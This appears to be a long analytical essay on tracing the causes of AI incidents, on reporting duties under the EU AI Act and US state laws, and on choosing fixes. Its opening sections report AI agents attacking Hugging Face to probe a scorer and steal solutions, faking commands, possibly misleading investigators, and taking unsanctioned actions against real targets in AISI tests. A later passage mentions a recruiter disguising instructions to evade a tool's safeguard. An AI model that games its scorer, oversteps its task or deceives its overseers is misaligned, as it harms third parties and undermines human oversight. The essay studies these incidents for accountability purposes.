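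The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as searching online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing solutions was secondary. Because the outside team couldn't query the main model, it couldn't rerun an agent without the board, or with a correct description of the scorer. Its account of motives therefore depends on reading transcripts, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

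Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of that reading. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, though every fake the team found was a small test.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test contributed to the behavior. None covered how the behavior had arisen in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the team says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. So the outside evidence covers the setup and the agents' reasoning, while the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI. METR had earlier proposed a fuller investigation that could take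 weeks or months. According to The Decoder, it would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the planned remedies would work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both reduced safeguards and actions that went against the agents' tasks. As CyberScoop reads it, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. That is a fair summary of the evidence, though less comfortable for OpenAI than a finding of misconfiguration would have been.

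### Comparing models in the same setup

If the setup alone caused the misbehavior, different models in the same setup should misbehave about equally often. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, seemed to provide such a comparison in August 2026. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm.

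In its *Incident Report*, AISI explains that it deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off, so the connection was not left open by mistake. The setup may still have contributed, because the testers had not explicitly told the agents what was off limits online, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI lists five possible contributing factors.

The figures of 17 and two are much weaker evidence about the models than they look, because they count actions and one run can contain several. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it ran the challenge 122 times across several models and that the 19 actions came from only 10 runs. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which divides the 122 attempts between two challenges. Comparing the models requires knowing how many runs each had on each challenge.

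The difference in actions per run depends heavily on how the runs were divided between the models. If Mythos 5 and Sol had 61 runs each, Mythos 5 took 8.5 times as many actions per run as Sol. If Mythos 5 had 100 runs and Sol had 22, the ratio falls to about 1.9. Now suppose each model had 61 runs and both were equally prone to such behavior. One model or the other would have at least nine of the ten affected runs about 1.7% of the time by chance. It would have at least eight about 9.5% of the time, so an eight-to-two split would not be strong evidence of a difference.

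Equal run counts would still not ensure equal conditions, because AISI had switched off some of Anthropic's safeguards and some of OpenAI's, and those that remained may not have been comparable. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* correctly reports that most of the behavior came from Mythos 5, but this count doesn't show that Mythos 5 is nine times as likely to misbehave.

The Hugging Face figures have the same problem. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Unless we know how many ran on each, those shares don't show which model was more prone to join the attack.

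### How much a model should tolerate

The best argument for holding the setup responsible is that the integrator knows, or can find out, what the system is connected to, and controls how it is configured. The model has only the text it receives, and in Anthropic's tests that text was false. Realistic targets are also normal in security exercises, so a model that refused whenever something looked real would be useless for authorised testing. If OpenAI's preliminary result holds up, changing the prompt and scaffolding can reduce the harm more than a hundredfold, and an integrator can change both in an afternoon.

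This argument works well only for what a model does before it has any reason to doubt its instructions. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified their actions as outside their task, so they didn't need a better prompt to tell them this.

Defenders of a stricter standard for models can also point to scale. Suppose 10,000 businesses build on one model and 1% make the same mistake with permissions. That mistake will then be in 100 products, and nobody can rely on all 100 businesses to notice it. Karl's false claim is foreseeable in the same way. Before releasing a model, developers can list common errors and tricks, such as a wrong statement about internet access, permissions that are too broad, a missing limit or a false claim of authority, and measure how the model behaves under each.

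"Foreseeable" has to mean something narrower than "possible", or the developer would be responsible for every reckless integrator. A more cautious model might resist an integrator who deliberately removes safeguards or writes a prompt like the one behind Grok's May incident, but no developer can fully prevent such misuse. It is reasonable to expect a model to stop or ask once it has clear evidence that its instructions are wrong or that someone will get hurt. An investigator can test this by replaying the run from the point where that evidence appeared, using the original model and others. If most models stop there and the original doesn't, misconfiguration explains how the run reached that point but not why it continued.

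Ruth asked a plain question and mentioned her heart tablets in her first message, which gave the assistant the information it needed, so the pharmacy can't blame her for the harm. The pharmacy's line about reassurance is an ordinary business instruction that any developer should expect. In the replays, the old model usually handled both that line and the outdated note, so the developer can't blame the pharmacy's prompt for all of the harm.

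## Deciding who must report while the cause is uncertain

The pharmacy and the model developer could argue for months about who contributed more to Ruth's bleeding, but a legal deadline for reporting can expire within days. Under the European Union's AI Act, the main causal question is whether the AI system as a whole led to the harm, which an investigator can usually settle much sooner.

Ruth's stay in hospital would count as serious harm to health. But the Act's main reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and a shop's chat assistant may not be one. If the assistant were a medical device, medical-device law would govern most of the reporting. A recruitment tool is more clearly high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

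Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores job applications and rejects those below a cut-off. An integrator built the tool on a rented model and sells it under its own name. In one month, the tool rejects 36 of the 40 applicants who asked for a disability adjustment, such as a sign-language interpreter at the interview. The rejections are unlawful, but nobody knows what caused them. The developer released a new version of the model shortly before. The tool's memory holds recruiters' notes about earlier hires, and the integrator's prompt favours people who "need little support to get started". One recruiter had also typed instructions meant to get around the tool's rule against using health information.

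The AI Act assigns duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Here the integrator is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, which has separate rules.

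### What makes an incident reportable

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The rejections fall under the third result. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would narrow that result to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. The draft's first example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. The example doesn't mention disability, but the integrator couldn't safely rely on that omission.

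The scale requirement is a bigger problem for an unfinished investigation. If the new model version caused the rejections, the tool is probably rejecting disabled applicants at every employer that uses it. If one employer's stored notes caused them, the total may be 36 people. An integrator that doesn't know the cause therefore doesn't know the scale, and could give that as a reason to wait.

That would be a weak excuse, because the Act contains no such requirement and the draft's recruitment example has no minimum number of applicants. The guidance would not bind a court either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, about its guidelines for general-purpose models, that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An integrator should also check whether a final version has replaced the draft and whether its national authority has published its own guide,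 as Spain's has.

### A link to the system is enough

The European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended to July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

Under the draft guidance, a causal link exists if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form, or probably would not have, without the incident or malfunction. This is close to the looser but-for test that an investigator uses in replays. Indirect harm also counts. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who passed.

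The integrator can test for this link quickly by deleting the sentence about the adjustment from each of the 40 applications and running them all again on a copy of the tool. If rejections fall from 36 to 14, the tool's decisions depend on the request, so a link between the tool and the unlawful rejections is at least reasonably likely. The integrator then knows that it must report, even though the test doesn't show whether the model, the memory or the prompt created that dependence. Finding that out could take the full set of conditions that the pharmacy ran for Ruth.

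The provider of a high-risk system must report regardless of which component failed. The model, the stored notes and the prompt are all parts of one AI system, and the integrator can't avoid reporting by proving that the developer's update was entirely to blame.

The draft makes one exception, for harm caused by unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. Harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is misuse that may result from predictable human behavior, must still be reported. It is easy to foresee that a recruiter will type "skip anyone who will need extra help", but it may not be foreseeable that one will spend an evening disguising that instruction until the tool accepts it. The integrator can use the exception only if it has good evidence that a user caused the harm, so the mere possibility that a recruiter manipulated the tool doesn't justify holding back a report.

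The timing rule is less clear. A final deadline, usually 15 days, runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so an integrator that doubts the link could claim it isn't yet aware of one. That reading would make the final deadline almost useless, because the provider must already report immediately once a link is reasonably likely. A more sensible reading is that the deadline starts to run when the integrator knows of the rejections and has some reason to connect them with its tool. After a death, the provider must report immediately once it suspects a link.

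The words about the deployer are also ambiguous. The integrator's deadline may run from the day the deployer noticed the pattern, so if the employer noticed it ten days before telling the integrator, the integrator would have only five days left. Or "where applicable" may refer only to cases in which the deployer has to file the report itself. It is safer to count from the earlier date.

### Investigating without altering the system

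Under Article 73, the provider reports before the full investigation. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

The draft guidance extends this rule from investigations to any change that could harm that later study. Such changes include updating the software or configuration of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring and modifying logs. By that standard, the integrator would have to inform the authorities before deleting the recruiters' notes or editing the prompt on the live tool. Replays on a copy would not require notice because they leave the live tool unchanged.

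The integrator has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. An early report therefore also lets it begin repairs sooner.

The rule binds only the provider of the high-risk system. The model developer can still change the integrator's tool by pointing its alias to a new version the day after the rejections come to light. The integrator can reduce this risk through its contract with the developer. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. That agreement could include the developer's promise to keep the incident version available and to announce any change.

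### What the employer must do

The employer has to act even if it doesn't know what went wrong. The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, gives it two duties. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the integrator or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. If it has identified a serious incident, it must immediately tell the integrator first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the integrator, it takes over the reporting duty in Article 73.

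The employer has some room to wait under the second duty, because it may say that it has seen odd rejections but hasn't identified a serious incident. It has much less room under the first duty, since 36 rejections out of 40 would give most employers reason to think the tool presents a risk.

### When someone else becomes the provider

An integrator that builds a recruitment tool and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start. Article 25 matters when a company changes or rebrands a system that someone else already sells. It becomes the provider in three situations:

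1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third situation is the easiest to enter by accident. If the employer had told a general AI office assistant to sort applications instead of buying a recruitment tool, the employer would probably be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and would have to report the rejections itself.

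The company that first sold the assistant would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to give the employer technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer could have to report on a system that it has few means of investigating.

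Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out or obtains a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, if the integrator's assessment covered monthly learning from recruiters' decisions, learning within that plan is not a substantial modification, so it doesn't change who the provider is.

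The integrator must report the rejections even if the tool learned to make them exactly as the assessment described, because the definition of a serious incident has no exception for planned changes.

An integrator might also invoke the second situation against the model developer, arguing that the developer's unplanned update substantially modified the recruitment tool and so made the developer its provider. The words "other third-party" in Article 25 leave room for this argument, but it is strained, because the developer changed its model and the integrator chose to let its tool follow the alias. Accepting the argument would also make a model developer the provider of thousands of products it has never seen.

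### The model developer's separate duty

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, have a separate duty under Article 55. According to *EU AI Act*, an unofficial online copy of the law, they must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* suggests that companies with both duties use the guidance as a reference and align their procedures.

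Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can follow to show that they comply, should report the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. They should also provide a root-cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They complete this analysis to the best of their knowledge and can submit it after an initial report.

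This list suggests that the developer's duty to report depends on whether its model played a part in the harm, even if the model was not at fault. If the new version caused the rejections, the developer clearly has to report. If the integrator's prompt favoured people who need little support, the model still treated that as a reason to reject a deaf applicant. The definition includes incidents to which a system leads indirectly, and under the Code developers should describe the inputs behind a harmful output. The developer should therefore report the incident and include the bad prompt, even if it argues that any model would have done the same, which replays with several models could test.

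The developer's case for not reporting is strongest when the model did only what it was supposed to do. Suppose the stored notes wrongly listed a deaf applicant as withdrawn, and the model correctly passed over withdrawn applications. The integrator would still have to report because its tool produced the rejection, but the developer could reasonably say that its model had no meaningful part in it.

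Even in a well-documented case, it can be unclear whether the Act requires a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI filed. One difficulty is that the Act doesn't cover testing models before they go on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. OpenAI was mostly testing an internal model, but the agents reached real systems.

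### Which duties apply now

The Commission said in 2025 that the reporting duty in Article 73 would apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, then postponed the rules that the duty depends on. Article 6(2), which classifies recruitment tools and other listed uses as high-risk, now applies from December 2, 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The rules for high-risk products and their safety components follow on August 2, 2028. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, the integrator almost certainly doesn't have to report under it yet.

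The model developer's duty already applies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

Unlike the EU's main reporting duty, the duty under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the models that require the most computation. An integrator or employer does not have to report under these state laws unless it also develops such a model.

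| Law | Who must report | What the report concerns | What triggers it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | The system | A causal link, or its reasonable likelihood | December 2, 2027, for recruitment tools |
| EU, Article 26 | Deployer | The system | An identified serious incident, or reason to suspect a risk | The same date |
| EU, Article 55 | Developer of a systemic-risk model | The model's part in a serious incident | A serious incident | Now |
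| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Its model | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Now |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Its model | A determination that a critical safety incident occurred | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Its model | Facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | January 1, 2028 |

The state laws are mainly about catastrophes. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the Illinois law covers risks that could cause mass casualties or significant property damage. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a system among the reportable events. Unlawful rejections of job applicants don't qualify. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state AI laws on bias and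 discrimination.

Cause still matters under these laws because of how they define catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. If an agent attacked a hospital network and dozens of patients died, the developer could argue that the integrator's scaffolding caused the attack and that its model did not materially contribute. The developer might need a long series of replays to check this, and the states differ in how far they let it delay reporting.

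New York's wording leaves more room for delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the governor's memo, under which the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer can postpone that determination by continuing to investigate. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the clock under the Illinois bill starts once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An outsider can later check what the developer had learned against its emails and logs.

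A developer does not need to know the root cause to file a New York report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items for the report: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

### The recruitment case under each law

In this table, the duties of the employer and the integrator are those that apply from December 2027. The developer's duty applies now.

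| Cause of the rejections | Employer, EU | Integrator, EU | Model developer, EU | Frontier developer, three US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Tells the integrator, then the national authority | Reports to the national authority | Reports to the AI Office | No report, because the harm isn't catastrophic |
| Memory | Same | Reports | Reports if the model's use of the notes contributed | No report |
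| Integrator's prompt | Same | Reports | Probably reports, because the model applied the prompt unlawfully | No report |
| User manipulation | Same | Reports if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable | Reports if the manipulation got past the model's own safeguards | No report |
| Unknown | Same | Reports once a link to the tool is reasonably likely | Should send an initial report once it has good reason to think its model was involved | No report |

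The integrator's column hardly changes from row to row, while the developer's changes in almost every row. This supports the view that the integrator must report no matter which component failed, and that the developer's duty to report depends on how much the model contributed. The developer's entries are less certain because the Act doesn't define how large that contribution has to be.

### How two parties can wait for each other

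The integrator can see that disabled applicants are being rejected, but it has no duty under the Act to report the rejections until December 2027. The developer has that duty but may never hear of them. It sees requests from one customer among thousands, and may not keep them. If the integrator asks whether the model changed, the developer may ask for proof of an incident before it investigates. The integrator may want to know that the model changed before it calls the rejections an incident.

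The developer can't fully excuse a failure to report by saying that nobody told it about the harm. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told companies in July 2026 that the monitoring expected under the Code can include analysis of how customers use a model. Such monitoring might catch a sudden change in thousands of recruitment decisions, but it would probably miss 36 rejections at one employer.

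From December 2027 the integrator will have its own deadline, which should end much of this waiting. National authorities must also immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the AI Office should learn about the rejections even if the developer doesn't hear of them. The AI Office can then require the developer to provide documents about the model. If one company makes both the model and the recruitment tool, it has no other company to wait for, and the AI Office supervises both.

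The employer and the integrator could still wait for each other. The employer may expect the integrator to say whether the rejections are a serious incident, while the integrator asks for applicant details that the employer hesitates to share because they include health data. The employer can avoid this delay by sending the counts, dates and redacted applications straight away.

The seller and the employer could also disagree about which of them is the provider. An employer that has heavily customised a tool may consider itself only a user, while the seller argues that Article 25 makes the employer the provider. If each relies on its own reading, neither reports. The best protection is a contract that names the reporting party and someone who will file the report if the two disagree. Such a clause can't override the Act, but it ensures that someone reports to an authority.

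Systems from different companies can also cause harm together. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system and one event cause each incident. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behavior can arise from interaction between AI systems.

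This is a fair criticism of the draft, though it matters less for a tool whose model, memory and prompt belong to one system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes a partial answer in the Commission's separate draft on classification, which counts several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. But if one company's tool scores applicants and another's agent sends the rejections, treating them as one system doesn't settle which company has to report.

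### Reporting before the cause is known

Article 73 makes early reporting much easier by allowing the provider to send an incomplete first report and complete it later. According to the draft guidance, one aim of the reporting duty is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns. An authority that receives similar reports from three integrators using the same model might suspect the model within a week. Each integrator on its own would see only its own prompt and memory and a few dozen strange rejections.

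False reports also create work for authorities. An authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification, and it must also report each serious incident to the Commission. One reason the draft guidance gives for its narrow reading of fundamental-rights incidents is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such reports could accumulate. Suppose 200 integrators compare rejection rates for disabled and other applicants once a month and report every difference that is significant at the 5% level. If none of the tools discriminates, they will still file about

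200 × 12 × 0.05 = 120

mistaken reports a year. Suppose they must also confirm the difference by rerunning the applications without the request for an adjustment, again at the 5% level. If errors in the two checks are independent, the number of mistaken reports falls to about six. But if each check detects 80% of real cases, the two together detect only 64%.

Because that loss is so large, the second check should not be a condition of reporting when people may be losing jobs unlawfully. A better rule would be to report at once when the difference is large or the harm severe, and to run the second check first when the difference is small and the integrator can finish the check within a day or two. At 36 rejections out of 40, the integrator should report the same day and do the reruns afterwards. If the difference disappears in the reruns, sending a short correction takes little effort.

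Naming a cause too early could do more damage than reporting too early. A first report that blames the developer's update could lead the authority and the other integrators to examine only the model, even if the recruiters' notes were responsible. The integrator should describe what happened, explain why it suspects the tool, and list the components that might be responsible without ranking them. It should also say which tests it has run and which records it needs from other companies.

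New York seems to allow something similar. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that developers can distinguish in their reports what they controlled from what third parties controlled. That makes it safer to report before the companies agree on a cause, provided the developer doesn't use the distinction to blame an integrator whose prompt it has never tested.

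## Choosing and checking a fix before the cause is settled

The pharmacy can stop the assistant from recommending ibuprofen before it knows the cause. It only needs a measure that lowers the rate of harmful answers, and some measures work within an hour. Removing the cause can take months, and the work is wasted if the pharmacy picks the wrong component.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that 1,000 customers a day have conversations like Ruth's, with the new model, an outdated note and the deployed prompt all present, and that all of them face the 30% rate of harmful answers from her replays. If the pharmacy waits five days for the developer to answer its questions, customers will receive

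1,000 × 0.30 × 5 = 1,500

harmful answers. If it switches at once to the plain prompt, which lowered the rate to 6% in the replays, they will receive

1,000 × 0.06 × 5 = 300.

Each rate comes from 200 replays, so the first total could range from about 1,200 to 1,850 and the second from about 170 to 510. Changing the prompt is better even in the least favourable case.

Returning to the old model lowered the rate to 4%, and emptying the memory lowered it to 3%. Each of the three removals is a good first measure because 21 of the 30 percentage points needed all three components together. The pharmacy can therefore choose mainly by speed. With invented delays, the five days look like this:

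| First measure | Takes effect after | Rate afterwards | Harmful answers in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 1,500 |
| Old model | 24 hours | 4% | 460 |
| Plain prompt | 1 hour | 6% | 310 |
| Empty memory for all affected customers | 12 hours | 3% | 285 |
| Plain prompt, then old model | 1 hour, then 24 hours | 6%, then 2% | 150 |
| No medicine advice | 1 hour | 0% | 13 |

Clearing the memory works better than changing the prompt only if it takes effect within about 14 hours. A quick prompt change followed by a rollback works better than either alone, and OpenAI did this with GPT-4o.

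Even at a 3% rate, 30 customers a day would get dangerous advice, so the pharmacy should suspend the assistant's medicine advice until it has a better fix. It can keep the rest of the assistant running and pass questions about painkillers to a pharmacist. This also carries a risk, because a customer who waits two hours for a pharmacist may just guess.

None of the three removals protects everyone with a similar memory or prompt. Emptying Ruth's memory helps only Ruth. Changing this pharmacy's prompt doesn't help customers of another chain whose prompt also favours reassurance. If the developer withdraws the new model everywhere, a customer with an old note and a prompt that favours reassurance still gets a harmful answer 4% of the time.

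These measures also come too late for customers who have already received harmful answers. The new version had been running for 16 days when the hospital called, so at 300 harmful answers a day the assistant had given about 4,800. The pharmacy should search its stored conversations for these answers and immediately warn the customers who received them, which could prevent more injuries than any choice in the table.

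### Comparing the measures

The speeds below are rough, and a company that has never practised a rollback will be slower.

| Measure | Speed | Users affected | Evidence at risk | Chance that the harm returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rollback | Hours to a day or more | Everyone on that version | Little, if the developer keeps the newer version | High at the next update, unless the developer finds the fault |
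| Prompt change | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the product | The old prompt, unless someone saves it | High if the prompt only suppresses a trained tendency |
| Memory quarantine | Minutes for one user, longer for a shared store | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Little; deletion would destroy much more | Moderate, because summaries and copies may survive |
| Narrower permissions | Minutes to hours | Everyone who needs the blocked action | The old settings, unless someone saves them | Low for that action; bad advice continues |
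| Suspension | Minutes | Everyone, including people the product was helping | Little, though logs keep expiring | Nearly certain if the product returns unchanged |

Quarantine means keeping a memory entry but stopping the software from using it. Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining an entry and recording what the software derived from it before deleting the entry. They also describe levels of use between full and none. The pharmacy could let the assistant see Ruth's old note as background but stop the scaffolding from using it to fill in the interaction checker's list.

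Deleting a system's public posts can also destroy evidence. During Grok's "white genocide" failure in May 2025, someone deleted many of the chatbot's posts within hours, Platformer reports. Removing offensive posts is reasonable, but unless xAI kept copies, nobody can count them or compare them with the prompt. For high-risk systems, EU law will also require providers to inform the authorities before making some of these changes.

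### How misattribution delays repair

A wrong fix takes time to build, and more time passes before anyone sees that it failed. Suppose injuries like Ruth's happen at random, on average once every two months. If the pharmacy retrains the model and the injury rate stays the same, there is a 61% chance of no injury in the next month and a 22% chance of none in the next three months. During that time the pharmacy would have good reason to think it had solved the problem, and it would probably stop looking for the cause.

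Ahad and colleagues open their paper with an invented company in this position, whose data breaches stop after retraining and return one reporting cycle later.

The opposite mistake is to clear one user's memory when the model is at fault. The support team clears the memory of each user who complains, the next answer is fine, and the team closes the ticket. Meanwhile, the new model keeps giving harmful answers to users who haven't complained. The team can repeat this repair hundreds of times without seeing the pattern, because it seems to work each time.

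Even when memory is the cause, deleting the entry may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite a study of SkillJack, an attack in which an agent turns planted records into a reusable skill (a stored procedure for later tasks). According to that study's abstract, 80% of such attacks still worked after the researchers deleted the original records.

A prompt patch can hide a tendency that training produced, as OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins did. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The patch did no harm because OpenAI had found the faulty reward and removed it from later training. If an integrator writes such a patch without telling the developer, it solves its own problem, but the developer doesn't learn about the fault.

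Serving software can hide faults in the same way. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper compiler bug, which then began to affect users. Before removing an old workaround, a company should test what happens without it, even if it seems unnecessary.

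A company can also identify the faulty component without identifying why it became faulty. xAI restored Grok's earlier prompt in May 2025, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February. Restoring the text didn't stop an employee from changing it again. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

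### How long repairs took

The companies' own accounts, with some press reports, give these dates for nine faults in 2025 and 2026:

| Fault | Began | First report or sign | Interim measure | Diagnosis | Final fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | By April 27 | New prompt, late on April 27 | Early assessment only, May 2 | Rollback, from April 28 |
| Grok, "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | May 14 | None reported | Public by May 15 | Earlier prompt, probably within hours |
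| Grok, antisemitic posts | July 7, 2025 | Morning of July 8 | Shutdown, about 3 p.m. on July 8 | Public on July 11 | New code, by July 11 |
| Claude serving faults | August 5, 2025, for the first of three | Early August | Rollbacks, September 2 to 12 | By September 12 | Last platform, September 18 |
| Codex complaints | Unknown | About mid-September 2025 | Removal of some older hardware | No single cause, October 31 | Several repairs, some still to come on October 31 |
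| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | End of the Nerdy setting, mid-March 2026; later a Codex instruction | Public on April 29, 2026 | New training without the reward; no date given |
| Claude Code, lower effort | March 4, 2026 | Soon after | Notices and a clearer setting | Known change | April 7 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | No separate date | None reported | More than a week's work | April 10 |
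| Claude Code, word limit | April 16, 2026 | No separate date | None reported | By April 20 | April 20 |

The fastest measures did not depend on a full explanation of the cause. xAI stopped Grok's July posts by switching the bot off about 16 hours after the faulty update. According to Engadget, xAI then experimented with removing instructions to find the lines responsible, and explained the fault three days after the shutdown. OpenAI completed most or all of its GPT-4o rollback within about five days, but was still studying the cause on May 2.

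Diagnosis wasn't enough to end the goblins, however, because GPT-5.5 was already in training.

Blaming the wrong cause or struggling to find the right one explains only part of these intervals. It explains much of the 15 days for Claude Code's lost reasoning, because Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug. It also contributed to the 44 days between the first serving fault and the last platform's repair, because three overlapping faults produced contradictory reports.

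Other delays had different origins:

- Claude Code's lower effort setting lasted 34 days mainly because of a product decision. Anthropic knew about the change and the complaints, but first tried startup notices and a more visible setting. Most users kept the default, so the company reversed it.
- OpenAI did not at first consider the goblins alarming.
- Anthropic's tests missed the serving faults, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. After it deployed the routing fix on September 4, another two weeks passed before the fix had reached every platform.
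- OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that free users had the old version back while paid users were still waiting.
- xAI ignored reporters' questions about Grok for more than a day in May, although the behavior had stopped within hours. That delayed the explanation but not the repair.

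Relying on a single fix date can mislead an investigator. In the GPT-4o case, free and paid users got the fix on different dates, so anyone comparing their experiences on April 29 has to know which group each person was in.

These accounts are a poor guide to how long Ruth's case would take. Companies choose which faults to explain. Of these nine, only the GPT-4o case involved users' stored memory, which OpenAI says made sycophancy worse in some cases. None reports a confirmed physical injury. An injury would put more pressure on the companies to act quickly, but they might share less if they expected a lawsuit.

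### Confirming a fix

The pharmacy should first replay Ruth's conversation with the fix in place. Even if 200 replays produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be almost 1.5%, or nearly 15 harmful answers a day. The pharmacy should decide what rate it can accept before it chooses the number of replays. It should also replay other customers' conversations, because a new line about warfarin could help Ruth without helping a customer who takes a different blood thinner.

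The scoring also has to include ordinary questions. An assistant that refuses to discuss any medicine will never approve ibuprofen for Ruth, but it also won't help a healthy customer with a headache. Anthropic tested Claude Code's word limit for several weeks without seeing a problem, and only a broader set of tests showed that the limit made its coding worse.

The next test is to restore the suspected factor in a copy of the system that can't reach customers. If the harm returns, the factor very probably contributed. If it doesn't, the improvement may have come from something else that changed at the same time.

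Restoring a factor works as a test only if the other components are as they were on the day of the incident. Suppose the pharmacy has changed its prompt and returned to the old model. Restoring the deployed prompt now raises the rate from 2% to 4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 200 replays. With the new model still in place, the same step raises the rate from 6% to 30%. An investigator who tested only the repaired system would wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered.

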